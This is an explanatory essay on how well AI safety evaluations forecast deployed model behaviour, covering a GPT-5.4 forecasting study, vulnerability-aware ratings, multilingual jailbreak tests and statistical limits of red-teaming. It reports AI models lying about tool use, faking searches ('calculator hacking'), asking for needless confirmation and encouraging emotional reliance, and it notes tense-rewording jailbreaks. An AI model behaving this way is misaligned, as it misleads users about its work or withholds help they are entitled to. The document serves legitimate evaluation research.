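| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2), observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
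| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth. For harmful content, the forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 categories. The forecasts for those categories add up to about 222 per 100,000, compared with 312 observed.

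### Comparison with ordinary tests and with no test

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that have previously caused misbehaviour, which OpenAI reports when it releases a model. Across three releases, categories of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. The test set correctly predicted seven, about as many as guessing would. Three of its six failures concerned extremism. None of the models gave unsafe replies on that subject in the test, although the observed rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

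There is no fixed way to convert a test-set score into a rate in use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts in the test set, about 330 times the rate in real conversations. For violence, the test-set rate was about 1,200 times the rate in real conversations.

The simulation had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one and so requires no test. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better on the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Developers test a new model mainly to find out what has changed, so the simulation's advantage in those 11 categories matters more than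 its average score suggests.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts. This overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates used as the forecast.

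Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release, then improved the method and replaced the forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or the test set (p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in its figures for these alternatives. The corrected result against the test set has p = 0.047, which the team says should not count as confirmation. The team deserves credit for publishing all three versions, but the evidence from forecasts made before a release is still limited.

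### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The observed rate was 21 times the prediction. (The method would have caught this habit when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, according to a later reconstruction.)

To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release a second time. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, and say they have since fixed it.

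This is good news for OpenAI, since engineers can repair equipment more easily than they can predict what users will do. It is less informative about transfer, because the remaining factor of 2.5 reflects about the smallest move a design can make, from ChatGPT's users in December and January to its users in March.

### Uses with no past traffic

A hospital or bank that builds its own service on the model moves it much further from the setting in which it was tested. The main study excluded conversations from business accounts, other companies' products and OpenAI's programming tool, and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts depend on the conversations sampled, and that their results are not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities to act.

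The researchers came closest to testing transfer when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations with other users therefore still have some predictive value, and outside researchers can obtain them. But both collections consist of ordinary chat, so WildChat would be a poor guide to how a model that issues refunds would behave.

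Tools make replay harder because a reply may depend on the state of a file or website at the time, and an unreleased model should not change real files during a test. The team had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. When this model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, its imitation was so realistic that a third model picked the real session only about half the time. This suggests that forecasts for such work are feasible, but does not show that they would be accurate.

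Even when the overall forecast is accurate, testers can miss a fault that affects a small group of users. Suppose a charity wants to use a model for debt advice, and 1% of past conversations are about debt. A sample of 200,000 conversations would include 2,000 about debt, and a fault that affects one debt conversation in 1,000 would appear only about twice. To look for such faults, the charity could replay its own old enquiries with the model, much as a hospital runs a silent trial, although people may write differently to a machine than to an adviser. If it has no old enquiries, it would have to start with a small, supervised group of users.

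Even a large test that replays conversations can miss rare catastrophic failures. If such a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### The same answer for different users

An answer that is harmless for one person can be dangerous for another, so an evaluator who knows nothing about the user cannot tell whether it is safe for them. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this missing information affects safety ratings. They wrote questions about health and money that anyone might ask, based on themes in Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems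 at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

Another model then rated the safety of the same answers twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". For clients with low vulnerability, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly. For those with medium vulnerability, it fell to about 4 on health questions. For those with high vulnerability, it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both subjects.

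Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could avoid this danger by describing their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, choosing either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap. Evaluators therefore need both more realistic questions and knowledge of what the user has left out.

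Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not check the ratings against a large set of human judgements, and a model that has just read a list of someone's problems may become more pessimistic. Nobody acted on the advice, so the ratings do not measure harm. But the ratings differed in the same direction for all three models and both subjects, and that direction makes sense. A debt charity that chose a model for its general rating of 5 would be giving it mainly to people for whom the rating was 3.

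### The same questions in other languages

Differences in language are easier to test because evaluators can translate the same prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Singapore's institute ran them on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people judged whether each reply was acceptable.

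On average, 85.1% of replies were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Vij and colleagues do not say which model had which score. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. Jailbreaking prompts got the lowest share of acceptable replies. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models replied acceptably to only about half of them. The two models could also differ greatly in a single language, by up to 31 percentage points in one category for Kiswahili.

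On privacy, English did worse than the other languages. Its share of acceptable responses was about 8% below that of the best language for one model and 14% below for the other. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since there were only 148 privacy prompts and comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates any difference.

The marking did not transfer well either. Vij and colleagues also had a third model judge the replies, which is much cheaper than paying people. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than about 5% in English. Most often, the judging model had accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. A developer that had checked its automatic judge only in English could therefore overestimate its model's safety in Japanese.

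*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 translated prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. By the 3/n rule, the English result is compatible with a rate of up to 4%, so chance does not easily explain the difference. However, software translated the prompts and marked the replies, and either step could have worked less well outside English.

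Even a perfectly translated test can be wrong for the place where it is used. One prompt in the joint test was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land*. The evaluators of the Cantonese replies worked in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was legal. Omissions are more worrying, since a translated set contains no prompts about dangers that its English-speaking designers never thought of. Local evaluators could add such prompts if they had enough control over the test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya's evaluators judged the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test themselves.

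The same network later tested models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The network mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the results are not a safety ranking.

### What a clean test can prove

Developers often want to cite a test in which nothing went wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about use from such a result. The test must include enough cases to detect the harm (statistical sufficiency). Its prompts must represent those the model will receive in use (distributional validity). A pass must reflect a general tendency to avoid harm, rather than a learned refusal of certain wordings (structural generalisation).

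The first condition comes from solving the 3/n rule for n, the number of prompts. The table shows how many prompts are needed to keep the chance of missing a harm below 5%, and how likely AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, is to miss it.

| Share of replies that are harmful | Prompts needed | Chance that 520 prompts reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
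| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur examined eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to test for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%. Testing for a rate of 0.001% would require a set more than 140 times the size of the largest. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, slightly too few to test for even a 1% rate.

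The rates that Williams and colleagues observed show which rows of the table matter. Extremist content appeared in 0.0046% of GPT-5.4's replies, so a test with ordinary prompts would need about 65,000 of them. Designers usually avoid needing so many by choosing prompts that provoke misbehaviour. This raises the harm rate, so a small test becomes informative, but about a different set of prompts. The first condition therefore becomes easier to meet and the second harder. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is not a criticism of a test meant to imitate attackers, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare such a test with.

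For rare harms, a more skilful search can help more than a longer list. When n independent trials find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ,

where q₁ is the chance that one trial finds harm in a dangerous model and q₀ is the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Suppose that a dangerous model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 0.77, so someone who began at 50% should still think it 44% likely that the model is dangerous. Now suppose that a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were, and 50% becomes 10%.

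Kaur chose these last figures for illustration. To measure the real ones, a developer would have to have the same team test a model known to be dangerous. Kaur reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish the team's success rate. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur also found only one result that gave both the number of harmful replies and the number of trials.

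The harm rates in Kaur's audit are assumptions, so the audit does not show that any particular model is unsafe. A larger test set also cannot make up for a failure of the third condition, because a model that refuses 100,000 requests in the present tense may still comply with one in the past tense.

### Describing the site before choosing the test

All of these tests start with the model, whereas *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation start with its own setting and choose tests afterwards. The organisation would first ask managers, staff and the people affected what they hope for and fear from the system. It would then use their answers to define what to measure, and separate what tests of the model's outputs can reveal from what someone has to observe in use. The result is a document called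 a Context Brief.

One example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to help it hire operations controllers, a safety-critical job, in 20 regions. The software ranks applicants, and staff can ask a chatbot about them. The evaluation measures productivity because a manager worries that the tool will create extra work, and it measures over-reliance because of a worry that staff will lose their skills. The ranking may also influence decisions because busy staff read the top applications first. Testing the model alone would not reveal this effect, even if the model's scores were accurate.

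The brief would do for software roughly what the file of collision records and local knowledge does for a road safety auditor. It could also reveal the support factors that Cartwright considers hard to list, such as staff with enough time to question a ranking. But Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with an example and do not test it, so there is no evidence yet that writing such a brief helps organisations predict harm. The brief also contains no forecast. Its most practical part may be the list of questions that only observation can answer, because the rail operator would then know what to count in the first few weeks, such as how often its staff open an application from outside the top ten.
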